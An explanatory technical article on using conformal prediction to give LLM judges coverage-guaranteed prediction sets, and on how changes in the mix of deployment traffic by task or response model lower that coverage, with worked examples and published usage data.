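# Prediction sets from LLM judges when the mix of deployment traffic changes

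## LLM judges, prediction sets and the coverage guarantee

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels another model's answers. Developers use judges where human review would cost too much or take too long, for example to compare two versions of a chatbot, grade summaries, or pick out answers that need a person's attention. Judges make mistakes, and a single score does not show how often. One way to show this is to give the user a prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible for an item. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction constructs these sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

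For a judge that labels answers correct or incorrect, a prediction set can hold one label, both or, rarely, neither. A set with exactly one label, called a singleton, gives a verdict, while a full set, which holds every label, does not. Coverage is the share of items whose true label is in their prediction set. The user chooses a tolerated share of misses, α, and aims for coverage of 1 − α, called the nominal level. Coverage below this level is called undercoverage.

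The chosen probability holds only if deployment traffic resembles the traffic that supplied the labeled examples. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) describes a case where the labeled examples come mostly from simple question answering, but deployment then brings more code, or answers from a different model. Coverage can then drop even though the judge has not changed.

### What a judge produces and what counts as the true label

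A judge's output can be a verdict (correct or incorrect, or "A" over "B" in a comparison) or a rating, usually from 1 to 5. Some users also ask the judge to state how confident it is. Where the software exposes token probabilities, meaning the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, the user can compare the probabilities of ratings such as "4" and "3". *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the position in the reply where the rating usually appears, takes the log probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 there, and merges tokens with the same meaning, such as "two" and "2".

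None of these numbers is trustworthy on its own. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that stated confidence tends to be too high and that confidence based on token probabilities is biased and unstable. Conformal prediction can work with inaccurate confidence numbers, as long as it has a number that tends to be larger when a label fits the item less well and a set of items with known labels.

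"Known" here means whatever the labeling procedure returns, so coverage is always measured against the recorded label. Shihab and Afrin label answers as correct or incorrect. They compare the last number in the answer with the answer key for grade-school math, and the option letter for multiple-choice questions. For code, they run the official unit tests in a sandbox. For dialogue summaries, they construct the labels by using some summaries that agree with a reference and others with a swapped name or an inserted contradiction. A separate verifier checked 1,200 of the labels and agreed with 86.9% of them. The verifier can also be wrong, so the 13.1% disagreement is not the labels' error rate, but it is larger than the 10% of misses that a 90% coverage level allows.

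The true label for a rating is a human opinion. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Sheng and colleagues keep the average of the three ratings, so a true label can be 4.33. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, round that average to a whole number, so the same summary can have a different true label in each study.

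### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present as a short recipe. Applied to a judge, it runs as follows:

1. Fix a nonconformity score, a number computed from the judge's output that is larger when a candidate label fits the item less well. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.8 of being correct, a simple choice scores the label "correct" at 0.2 and "incorrect" at 0.8.
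2. Take a calibration set of n items with known true labels, and compute the score of each item's true label.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new item, keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Shihab and Afrin use 150 calibration items in each of their main question-answering experiments. At the 90% level, 151 × 0.9 is 135.9, so the threshold is the 136th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, a label stays in the set when the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.30. An answer that the judge rates 0.95 likely to be correct then gets a set containing only "correct", and an answer rated 0.60 gets both labels.

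If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60, and an answer at 0.55 would get an empty set. Empty sets can occur only when the threshold is below 0.5, which happens only if the judge gave the right label a probability above 0.5 on at least 136 of the 150 calibration items. A weaker judge gets a threshold of 0.5 or more, and every answer with a probability between one minus the threshold and the threshold gets a full set.

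Very small calibration sets don't produce useful prediction sets. With fewer than nine calibration items at the 90% level, or fewer than 19 at the 95% level, the rank in step 3 is larger than n, so no score has that rank. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and every prediction set contains every possible label.

An equivalent form of the rule gives each candidate label a conformal p-value, which is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's own, plus one for the new item, divided by n + 1. The procedure keeps the label if this value exceeds α. With 150 calibration items at the 90% level, it keeps a label if at least 15 calibration scores are at least as large as the label's own. Weighted methods for changed traffic start from this form because weights can replace the counts.

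### Why exchangeable data give coverage

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Informally, the order of the items carries no information. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent.

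If the 150 calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, and the developer fixed the scoring rule without looking at them, then the 150 calibration scores and the score of the new item's true label are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 151. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 136th smallest calibration score, or equivalently, when its rank among all 151 scores is 136 or lower. The probability of this is 136/151, or about 90.07%.

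The same reasoning works for any n and α. Without ties, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise it. The reasoning doesn't rely on any property of the judge, so the result holds even if the judge is poor.

The n + 1 in step 3 also follows from this argument. A developer who took the 90th percentile of the calibration scores would use the 135th of 150, and coverage would be 135/151, or 89.4%. The correction is small here but grows as the calibration set shrinks.

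Developers can easily violate the requirement that the score be fixed in advance. A developer who tries several judge prompts on the calibration set and keeps the best one has picked the prompt that happens to suit those items. The calibration items will then tend to have lower scores than new items, so the threshold will be too low. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates include a similar case as an exercise, in which an analyst picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration data, and the coverage guarantee fails even though the data are exchangeable. Choosing the prompt on separate data avoids the problem. Such care does not help if new items come from different traffic, because they are then not exchangeable with the calibration items.

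### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is for overall coverage, so coverage can still be very uneven across groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of sets that always cover a group with 90% of the items and never cover the remaining 10%.

The coverage guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but in practice the developer draws one and keeps it. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) studies coverage for a given calibration set. For independent items and scores without ties, the long-run coverage of a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are the rank of the threshold, k, and n + 1 − k. This is because only the ranks of the scores matter, so one can treat the scores as uniform draws between 0 and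 1, and the k-th smallest of n such draws has exactly this distribution.

With 150 calibration items at the 90% level, long-run coverage follows a Beta(136, 15) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 90.07% and its standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points. Around 46% of calibration sets give long-run coverage below 90%, and around 3% give coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the usual guarantee as controlling only the mean of this distribution, and the lower tail as showing how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

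More calibration items narrow the spread. With 50 items, as in Shihab and Afrin's dialogue-summary experiments, the standard deviation is 4.1 points. With 1,000, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, it is 0.9 points. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates also give a simple formula that bounds the chance of falling short by a given margin, but the bound is very loose at these sizes. With 150 items, the formula puts the chance of a five-point shortfall at no more than 47%, while the Beta distribution puts it at 3%.

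Measuring coverage on a limited batch of test items adds another source of noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the measured coverage then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 150 calibration items and 150 test items, its standard deviation is 3.4 points, so a single measurement of 87% is consistent with a procedure that works correctly.

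The coverage guarantee does not ensure that the sets are small. If the scores were random noise, each label would stay in the set about 90% of the time. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the sets would contain about 1.8 labels on average, so they would be useless even though they were valid. A mean size close to 1.8 at the 90% level is therefore a warning sign that the judge's output carries little information about the label.

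### Results for judges under matched traffic

So far, researchers have applied the method to judges mainly by randomly splitting a benchmark into calibration and test items. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so these studies show how the method behaves when deployment traffic matches the calibration data.

Sheng and colleagues had three judges, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, rate 1,600 SummEval summaries, 1,400 dialogue summaries, and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each from the ROSCOE collection. These models are weak compared with the best ones of late 2026, and a stronger judge might well give narrower prediction sets, although the theorem would be the same. They compared nine conformal methods at the 90% level over 30 random splits of each dataset, using half for calibration and half for testing. Seven of the methods fit a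 regression from the judge's log probabilities to the human rating and return an interval on the 1–5 scale, so the maximum width is 4.

On SummEval, coverage was close to the nominal level. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) estimates a low and a high quantile of the human rating and shifts both by a conformal threshold. With GPT-4o mini, it covered between 90.9% and 94.2% of ratings, depending on the criterion, with mean interval widths from 1.15 for consistency to 2.87 for coherence. R2CCP, which uses a neural network to estimate how likely the rating is to fall in each part of the scale, covered between 89.4% and 90.9%, with mean widths from 0.69 to 2.62. Because human ratings take only certain values, Sheng and colleagues then moved the ends of each interval to permitted ratings, so that [2.2, 3.9] could become [2, 4]. This raised R2CCP's coverage to between 91.0% and 93.4% and left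 the mean widths almost unchanged.

Several methods fell well short of the target coverage on ROSCOE. With GPT-4o mini and before the adjustment, R2CCP's coverage was between 84.0% and 85.9%, and a histogram-based method's was between 68.9% and 78.7%. CQR covered more than 95%, but its intervals were between 3.0 and 3.8 wide, out of a maximum of 4.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets led to poor calibration, but this is at best part of the explanation. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more between draws without lowering the average, and these figures are averages over 30 splits. With about 100 calibration and 100 test items, such an average should have a standard error below one point. Something else must have broken the conditions of the theorem, possibly overfitting. The experiment's description mentions a calibration half and a test half, but the regression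 methods also need training data. If Sheng and colleagues used the same items to fit the regression and set the threshold, the calibration scores would be too low, especially in small samples. This would fit their finding that the average coverage of R2CCP rose toward 90% as the calibration set grew.

Failures also occurred on larger datasets. With GPT-4o mini and 800 calibration items, one of the two methods designed for ordered labels covered only 13.7% of fluency ratings on SummEval. A developer who uses anything more elaborate than the four-step recipe should measure coverage on held-out labeled items before relying on the nominal level.

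Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, extends this work by averaging the intervals of several judges, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. An average of valid intervals is not necessarily valid, so Liu sets aside another 10% of the data and runs split conformal prediction a second time, scoring each item by how far the human rating falls outside the averaged interval. On a ROSCOE dataset, 10% is about 20 items. With so few, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Coverage averages 90.5% if the cutoff is the 19th smallest score and 85.7% if it is the 18th. Liu's proof uses the 19th, but the description of the algorithm uses the plain 90% quantile, which would be the 18th.

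Gupta and Kumar used a simpler nonconformity score, the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the rounded human rating. Four judges rated 240 SummEval summaries (30 documents, eight summarization systems) on each of the four criteria with a single whole number from 1 to 5. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion reached the 90% target over 20 random half splits, with coverage from 92.8% to 100%. The sets were large, averaging about 3.0 of the five possible ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, 4.8 for consistency and 4.9 for fluency.

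Gupta and Kumar conclude that judges are unreliable on fluency and consistency. Sheng and colleagues obtained their narrowest intervals on these two criteria, using the same collection of summaries and two of the same judges, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The choice of score probably explains most of the difference. In Sheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini's raw fluency ratings differ from the human average by a mean of 1.98 points. With a score based on the raw difference, this gap produces a high threshold and sets that include nearly every rating. A regression can learn the gap and correct for it, and the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals are off by only 0.49 points. The comparison is not exact because the two studies used different prompts, samples and rounding.

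The simple score also limits how much one can learn about an individual item from the size of its set. Gupta and Kumar propose using set size to decide whether to trust a particular rating, and report a correlation of 0.58 between size and the judge's error across all judges and criteria. However, within one split the threshold is the same for every item, so for a given judge and criterion the sizes differ only because the scale ends at 1 and 5. With a threshold of 2, for example, the set contains five labels if the judge's rating is 3 but only three if it is 5. Most of the correlation seems to come from differences between criteria, since within single criteria it is 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance.

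### Coarse scores and overcoverage

Many of Gupta and Kumar's coverage figures are far above the nominal level. Their score can take only five values, 0 to 4, so ties are common. With ties, the upper limit on coverage from the ranking argument no longer applies. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that this limit must be raised by the probability that the new score equals some calibration score, which is close to 1 with five possible values and 120 calibration items.

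Suppose that the judge agrees with the human rating on 40 of the 120 calibration items, is off by one on 75, and is off by two on 5. The nominal levels of 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% call for the 115th, 109th, 103rd and 97th smallest score. All four are equal to 1. The developer gets the same sets at every level, and they cover about 96% of items. The published results follow this pattern:

| Judge and criterion | 95% level | 90% level | 85% level | 80% level |
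|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, relevance | 96.4% / 2.98 | 96.1% / 2.82 | 96.1% / 2.82 | 96.1% / 2.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consistency | 99.2% / 4.97 | 99.2% / 4.97 | 88.9% / 4.26 | 88.9% / 4.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, fluency | 96.7% / 4.76 | 96.7% / 4.76 | 96.7% / 4.76 | 96.7% / 4.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, coherence | 97.9% / 4.59 | 97.1% / 4.51 | 89.9% / 3.46 | 87.6% / 2.98 |

*Coverage and mean set size (out of five ratings) at four nominal levels, from Gupta and Kumar.*

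For Qwen-2.5-72B on fluency, the choice of α makes no difference. For Llama-3.1-70B on consistency, coverage drops by ten points between the 90% and 85% levels. The last row changes more gradually. This can happen because the figures are averages over 20 splits, and the threshold may differ between splits.

A finer score, such as one built on token probabilities, removes most ties. Adding a tiny random number to each score also breaks ties, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that this is enough to restore the upper limit, but two identical items can then receive different sets. Ties also affect correct/incorrect labels when a judge's confidence scores are all round numbers, such as 80% or 90%.

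Overcoverage of this kind can also hide the effect of a change in traffic. Llama-3.1-70B's relevance sets cover 96.1% of items at a nominal level of 80%, so coverage could fall by 16 points before a developer comparing it with the nominal level noticed a problem.

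## How a change in group shares lowers coverage

Split conformal prediction applies one threshold to every item, whether the judge is scoring a trivia answer or a program. Judges handle some kinds of items better than others, so a single threshold can cover nearly all the true labels in one part of the traffic and miss many in another. If the mix of traffic changes, overall coverage can change too, and one can calculate by how much.

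### The coverage identity

Divide the traffic into groups, for example by task, so that every item belongs to exactly one group. Let p be a group's share of the source traffic, which supplied the calibration set, and q its share of the deployment traffic. Let c be the group's coverage at the chosen threshold. Overall coverage is the average of the group coverages, weighted by the shares:

- source coverage = sum over groups of p × c
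- deployment coverage = sum over groups of q × c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the identity:

change in coverage = sum over groups of (q − p) × c

The same c appears in both lines because the threshold stays fixed and each group still contains the same kinds of items. If the kinds of items within a group changed, c would change too.

The identity also limits how large the change can be. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the share that some groups gain equals the share that others lose. Call this amount d. It is half the sum of the absolute changes |q − p|, because that sum counts the gains once and the losses once. To get the change in coverage, take the average coverage of the groups that gained, subtract the average coverage of the groups that lost, and multiply by d. Each group counts in these averages in proportion to how much it gained or lost. Both averages lie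 between the lowest and the highest group coverage, so:

size of the change ≤ d × (highest c − lowest c)

A large loss of coverage therefore requires both a large shift in traffic and a large gap in coverage between groups. If every group has the same coverage, changing the shares does not affect the total. If traffic shifts toward groups with higher coverage, overall coverage rises. The sets remain valid, but the threshold is then higher than necessary, so users may get full sets where a lower threshold would have given a verdict.

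### A running example

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration items. Of these, 300 are short question answering, 100 are code, and 100 are adversarial factuality, meaning questions written to draw out a false answer, such as a popular misconception. At the 90% level, 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The true labels of the other 49 items score above it, and the prediction sets miss them. Suppose that 12 of the misses are in short question answering, 9 in code and 28 in adversarial factuality, and that deployment then brings far more adversarial questions:

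| Group | Items | Misses | Coverage c | Source share p | Deployment share q | (q − p) × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question answering | 300 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.384 |
| Code | 100 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adversarial factuality | 100 | 28 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.288 |
| All | 500 | 49 | 0.902 | 1 | 1 | −0.096 |

Coverage falls from 0.902 to 0.806, although the judge and the threshold have not changed. Misses per 1,000 items rise from 98 to 194, and 168 of the 194 are on adversarial questions.

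The share that moved, d, is 0.4, and the gap in coverage between the best and the worst group is 0.96 − 0.72 = 0.24, so the bound is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. The loss equals this bound because all of the share that moved came from the group with the highest coverage and went to the group with the lowest.

The same amount of movement in the shares can lower coverage much less, or even raise it. If the 0.4 had gone to code, coverage would have been 0.882, a loss of two points. If short question answering had grown to 0.8 and the other two groups had shrunk to 0.1 each, coverage would have risen to 0.931. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the amount of movement alone and also needs the group coverages.

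The misses in this example are made up, but the shares come from Shihab and Afrin's constructed experiments. They use three mixes, 0.6/0.2/0.2, 0.2/0.6/0.2 and 0.2/0.2/0.6, and test all six moves from one mix to another. No group's share changes by more than a factor of three, and every group appears in both source and deployment traffic.

More calibration data from the same source would not prevent the loss of coverage. It would only reduce the variation in coverage between calibration sets, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at 500 items. With 50,000 items in the same 0.6/0.2/0.2 mix, the developer would have a very precise threshold for a mix that doesn't match deployment traffic.

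A developer who doesn't know the deployment shares can still use the bound. If no more than 0.2 of the traffic moves between groups, coverage in the example stays at 0.854 or higher. However much traffic moves among these three groups, coverage can't fall below 0.72, the coverage of the worst group. Both limits are only as accurate as the group coverage estimates used to calculate them. An estimate of 0.72 from 100 items has a standard error of about 0.045, so the worst group's true coverage could be below 0.65.

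### Why one threshold covers groups unequally

A group's coverage depends on the probabilities the judge assigns as well as on its accuracy, so the group where the judge is least accurate does not always have the lowest coverage. Suppose a correct/incorrect judge uses the earlier threshold of 0.70, which keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.30, and prefers the right label for 70% of the items in each of two groups. In the first group, it always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.6. The true label then has a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, so it is always in the set, and coverage is 100%. In the second group, the judge always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9. The true label then has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so it is in the set only when the judge prefers it, and coverage is 70%.

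The judge is equally accurate in both groups, but in the second it assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, and only these confident mistakes cause misses. If traffic shifts toward the first group, coverage rises and users get more full sets. A shift toward the second group lowers coverage but produces more singletons, so a developer who watches only set size could mistake it for an improvement.

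No set is empty at this threshold, so every miss is a set containing only the wrong label. If this were also true in the running example, 28% of the adversarial questions would get a clear but wrong verdict.

### Task groups and response-policy groups

Task groups divide the traffic by what users ask for, as in the running example. A group's share changes when the users or their needs change. For instance, if a company opens its internal chatbot to its engineers, the share of coding requests goes up.

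Response-policy groups divide the traffic by the model or procedure that produced each answer, including any standing instructions. Suppose a company sends 80% of its users' questions to a small model and 20% to a large one, and then reverses the split. The users and their questions stay the same, but the judge now scores a different mix of answers.

Shihab and Afrin use groups of this kind in their constructed experiments. For question answering, three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct) write the answers, and each mix takes a different share of its answers from each model. For dialogue summaries, the groups are faithful summaries, summaries with a swapped name and summaries with a contradiction.

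In the summary experiments, the response policy also determines the label, since only the faithful summaries count as correct. Changing the mix from 0.6/0.2/0.2 to 0.2/0.2/0.6 cuts the share of correct summaries from 60% to 20%. Real models produce both correct and incorrect answers, so replacing one model with another will rarely change the balance of labels this much.

A model upgrade is the most abrupt change in response-policy shares. The old model's share goes from 1 to 0 and the new model's from 0 to 1, so d is 1 and coverage changes by the full difference between the two groups, even if users ask the same questions as before. The calibration set contains no answers from the new model, so the developer has no estimate of coverage on those answers.

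Upgrades of this kind are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models that ChatGPT had used by September 2025. It also reports that OpenAI occasionally updates a model's weights and its system prompt, the instructions sent with every query. The response policy can therefore change while the product keeps its name.

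The two kinds of groups are also connected, because users choose different models for different tasks. In the March edition of the Economic Index, its reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones in February. Opus was the most capable class of model available to them. More coding would therefore bring more Opus answers, even if users' choice of model for each task stayed the same.

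### Evidence that judge reliability differs by task

The clearest measurements by task come from judges that score answers about images. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images and text as input: LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026. The models rated 5,717 answers from 14 task categories on a scale from 1 to 5, and a single human annotator had rated each answer on the same scale.

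Kumar and colleagues calibrated each task separately with R2CCP, the neural-network method that gave narrow intervals for text judges. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 10 random splits. The interval width for each task therefore shows how wide R2CCP's intervals need to be to reach that target.

| Task | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the look of images (AesBench) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
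| Questions about everyday photos (COCO) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 |
| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 |

*Mean interval width (maximum 4) by task and judge for six of the 14 tasks, from Kumar and colleagues.*

LLaVA-Critic's widest intervals are 68% wider than its narrowest. The order of the tasks by width is similar for all three judges. Across the 14 tasks, LLaVA-Critic's widths have a rank correlation of 0.93 with Phi-4's and about 0.8 with Gemini's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that width depends mainly on the task. However, two of the judges have their widest intervals on infographics, while Gemini's are wider on mathematics.

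To show that a common threshold covers tasks unequally, one needs each group's coverage under a single calibration, because different interval widths alone are not enough. Kumar and colleagues sorted tasks into easy, medium and hard groups by the width of their intervals in a pilot run, then calibrated LLaVA-Critic on all tasks together. Coverage was 99.0% for the easy group, 99.1% for the medium group and 96.7% for the hard group. The intervals for hard tasks were hardly wider than those for easy ones, with group means between 3.55 and 3.63.

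By the identity, these differences are too small to lower coverage much. About a third of the items are in the hard group. If all the traffic came from it, coverage would fall from about 98% to 96.7%, still far above the 90% target. Coverage stays this high because the ends of the intervals had been moved to whole ratings, which raised overall coverage from 90.0% to 98.1% and left few misses in any group. The drawback is that the resulting intervals take up about nine-tenths of the scale.

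In the same experiment, the gap is much larger when the answers are grouped by their true rating. Before the adjustment, LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered only 53.0% of the answers the annotator rated 1, compared with 86.9% of those rated 2 and between 92% and 100% of the rest. The judge rates the worst answers about 1.7 points too high on average, so its intervals for them are often too high to include the true rating.

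Changing the response policy can lower or raise coverage because it can change the share of bad answers. Answers with a true rating of 1 make up about 12% of the data. If a weaker model raised this share to 30% and the other ratings shrank in proportion, overall coverage would fall from about 90% to about 83%. If a better model gave no such answers, coverage would rise to about 95%. These estimates assume that the judge scores the new model's bad answers as it scored the old one's. A developer also can't measure the share of each rating in deployment traffic without knowing the true ratings.

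These results all come from random splits of one benchmark, so they show that coverage can be unequal but don't test a change in traffic. Shihab and Afrin tested text judges on such changes and found average coverage of 88.2% when they calibrated on one task and deployed on another.

### How fast the mix of traffic changes

Published usage data show that task shares can move a long way in a year. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic:

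| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |

The combined share of writing and technical help fell by about 19 percentage points, so d is about 0.19. If a judge's coverage varied across these topics as much as in the running example, prediction sets calibrated on July 2024 data would have lost at most 4.6 points of coverage by July 2025. With narrower topics, d would be the same or larger, because shifts within a broad topic would also count.

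Part of the change came from new features. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia messages spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT got new image-generation capabilities, and the share stayed higher afterward. A smaller increase followed the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, when the multimedia share rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

An even larger change took place on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) reports that programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, but a judge scores one answer at a time, so its traffic should be counted in requests. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If whole requests differed in length by the same factor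 throughout the year, programming would have grown from 3–4% of requests to 20–25%. That change would be about 20 points instead of 40, close to the figure for ChatGPT.

Response-policy shares also changed on OpenRouter, even within a single kind of task. In May 2025, proprietary models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens, and open models from outside China handled 22%. By late 2025, their shares were 42% and 43%. If a judge had scored roleplay answers on the platform, at least 28% of its traffic would have moved from one class of models to another.

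Shares can also change within days. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of the Economic Index that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. A developer who collects calibration items only on weekdays will have the wrong mix every weekend. Collecting them over whole weeks fixes the average, but coverage can still be too low on some days and too high on others.

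Some changes are partly seasonal and partly lasting. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks, which are temporary. It also attributes part of the overall change to new, more casual users, who may stay.

None of these figures can replace a developer's own counts. Technical help fell by more than half as a share of ChatGPT messages while programming grew rapidly on OpenRouter. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools and to the API, which lets other software use the models. Anthropic reports a similar move from Claude.ai to its own API. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's shares to match the OpenRouter trend could have moved them in the wrong direction.

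## Choosing the groups and counting them in deployment traffic

To correct for a change in the mix of traffic, a developer has to divide the traffic into groups and estimate each group's share before and after the change. Counting is usually easy because it requires no labels. Choosing the groups is harder, because accurate counts don't help if the change happens within the groups.

### What makes a division useful

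Coverage should differ between groups. Separating two groups with the same coverage only leaves fewer labels in each.

The distribution of items and labels within each group should also be the same before and after the shift. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) describes a two-step draw in which a group is picked according to the shares, and then an item and its label are picked from that group's distribution. Only the shares may differ between source and deployment traffic. The items in a group don't have to be similar. For example, a code group can mix easy and hard problems, as long as the proportion of hard ones stays the same.

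Every group in deployment traffic must occur in the calibration data, because the share ratio q/p is undefined when a group's source share p is zero. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method treats the scores of a missing group as infinite. At the 90% level, if missing groups make up more than 10% of deployment traffic, the threshold becomes infinite and every item gets a full set.

The developer must also be able to tell an item's group without knowing its label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* allows groups that depend on the label, which is useful for ensuring coverage on correct and incorrect answers separately. But the developer can't count such groups in unlabeled traffic, so the true ratings can't be used as groups.

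### Task tags, response policies and text clusters

Response policies are usually the easiest groups to count, because a developer can log which model and system prompt produced each answer. But the models in use keep changing. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The platform served 9,174 models in that time, and the DeepSeek models that dominated the early months later lost share to newer ones. No developer could label a sample for each model. Merging models into families would leave few enough groups to label, but this works only if the mix within each family stays stable or the judge behaves the same way on all its members.

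In some applications, the developer can tell the task from the feature the user opened, but a general chatbot needs a classifier. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a Google text-classification service to tag 20,000 requests, merged its categories into ten, and trained a smaller model on those tagged requests to tag a sample of 100,000. The smaller model could give a request two tags. For prediction sets, each item has to be in exactly one group, so a developer would keep the tag with the higher confidence or make a separate group for each common pair.

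Grouping by task alone can miss differences between response policies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has a J of 0. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J on math questions was 0.64 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. A second judge, Mistral Large, had a similar gap on biology (0.09 and 0.38), so the gap probably wasn't caused by a Gemma model judging its own family. J does not determine coverage, which also depends on the judge's confidence, but a developer with these results should not assume that the two models' biology answers can share a group.

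Text clusters need neither tags nor logs. Shihab and Afrin used them for 336 transfers from one task to another, where task tags would have failed because the deployment task did not occur in the source data. They computed features from word frequencies and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the items into three groups. However, items with similar wording can be very different for a judge. When they compared the labels of source and deployment items within clusters, they found significant differences in 71 of the 336 transfers. They found none in the experiments with known response policies, but they had built the data for those experiments so that each group stayed the same, and they compared fewer items.

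*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024) proposes another option, choosing groups whose items need similar score thresholds. This targets the differences that affect coverage, but it requires labeled data.

### How many groups

With too few groups, a change in the mix can fail to appear in the counts. Suppose the developer in the running example had merged short question answering and adversarial factuality into a single "questions" group. Its share would be 0.8 before and after the shift, and the share of code would stay at 0.2, even though coverage fell from 0.902 to 0.806.

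Using too many groups leaves too few labels in each. Five tasks and four models make 20 groups, so 150 calibration items would give each group seven or eight on average, fewer than the nine needed for a separate threshold at the 90% level. Methods that combine the groups' scores can work with fewer items per group, but the few items in a small group may still represent it badly.

*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, calls this the problem of the reference class and describes starting with no division, then splitting the data further as labeled examples accumulate. For a judge, a reasonable first split is between the groups whose coverage is expected to differ most, among those whose shares of traffic are likely to change.

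### Fixing the division and separating the samples

The developer has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores and labels. A developer who compares several groupings and keeps the one with the smallest prediction sets will tend to get a threshold that is too low for new items, because that grouping is likely to give little weight to items whose scores were high by chance. Choosing a judge prompt on the calibration set tends to cause the same problem.

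Shihab and Afrin use separate items for each step:

| Use | Question answering, grouped by response policy | Transfers between tasks, grouped by text cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the groups | none | 60 source, 80 deployment |
| Counting shares | 120 source, 120 deployment | 60 source, 80 deployment |
| Calibration | 150 | 120 |
| Comparing labels within groups | 30 source, 30 deployment | 120 source, 120 deployment |
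| Testing coverage | 150 | 140 |

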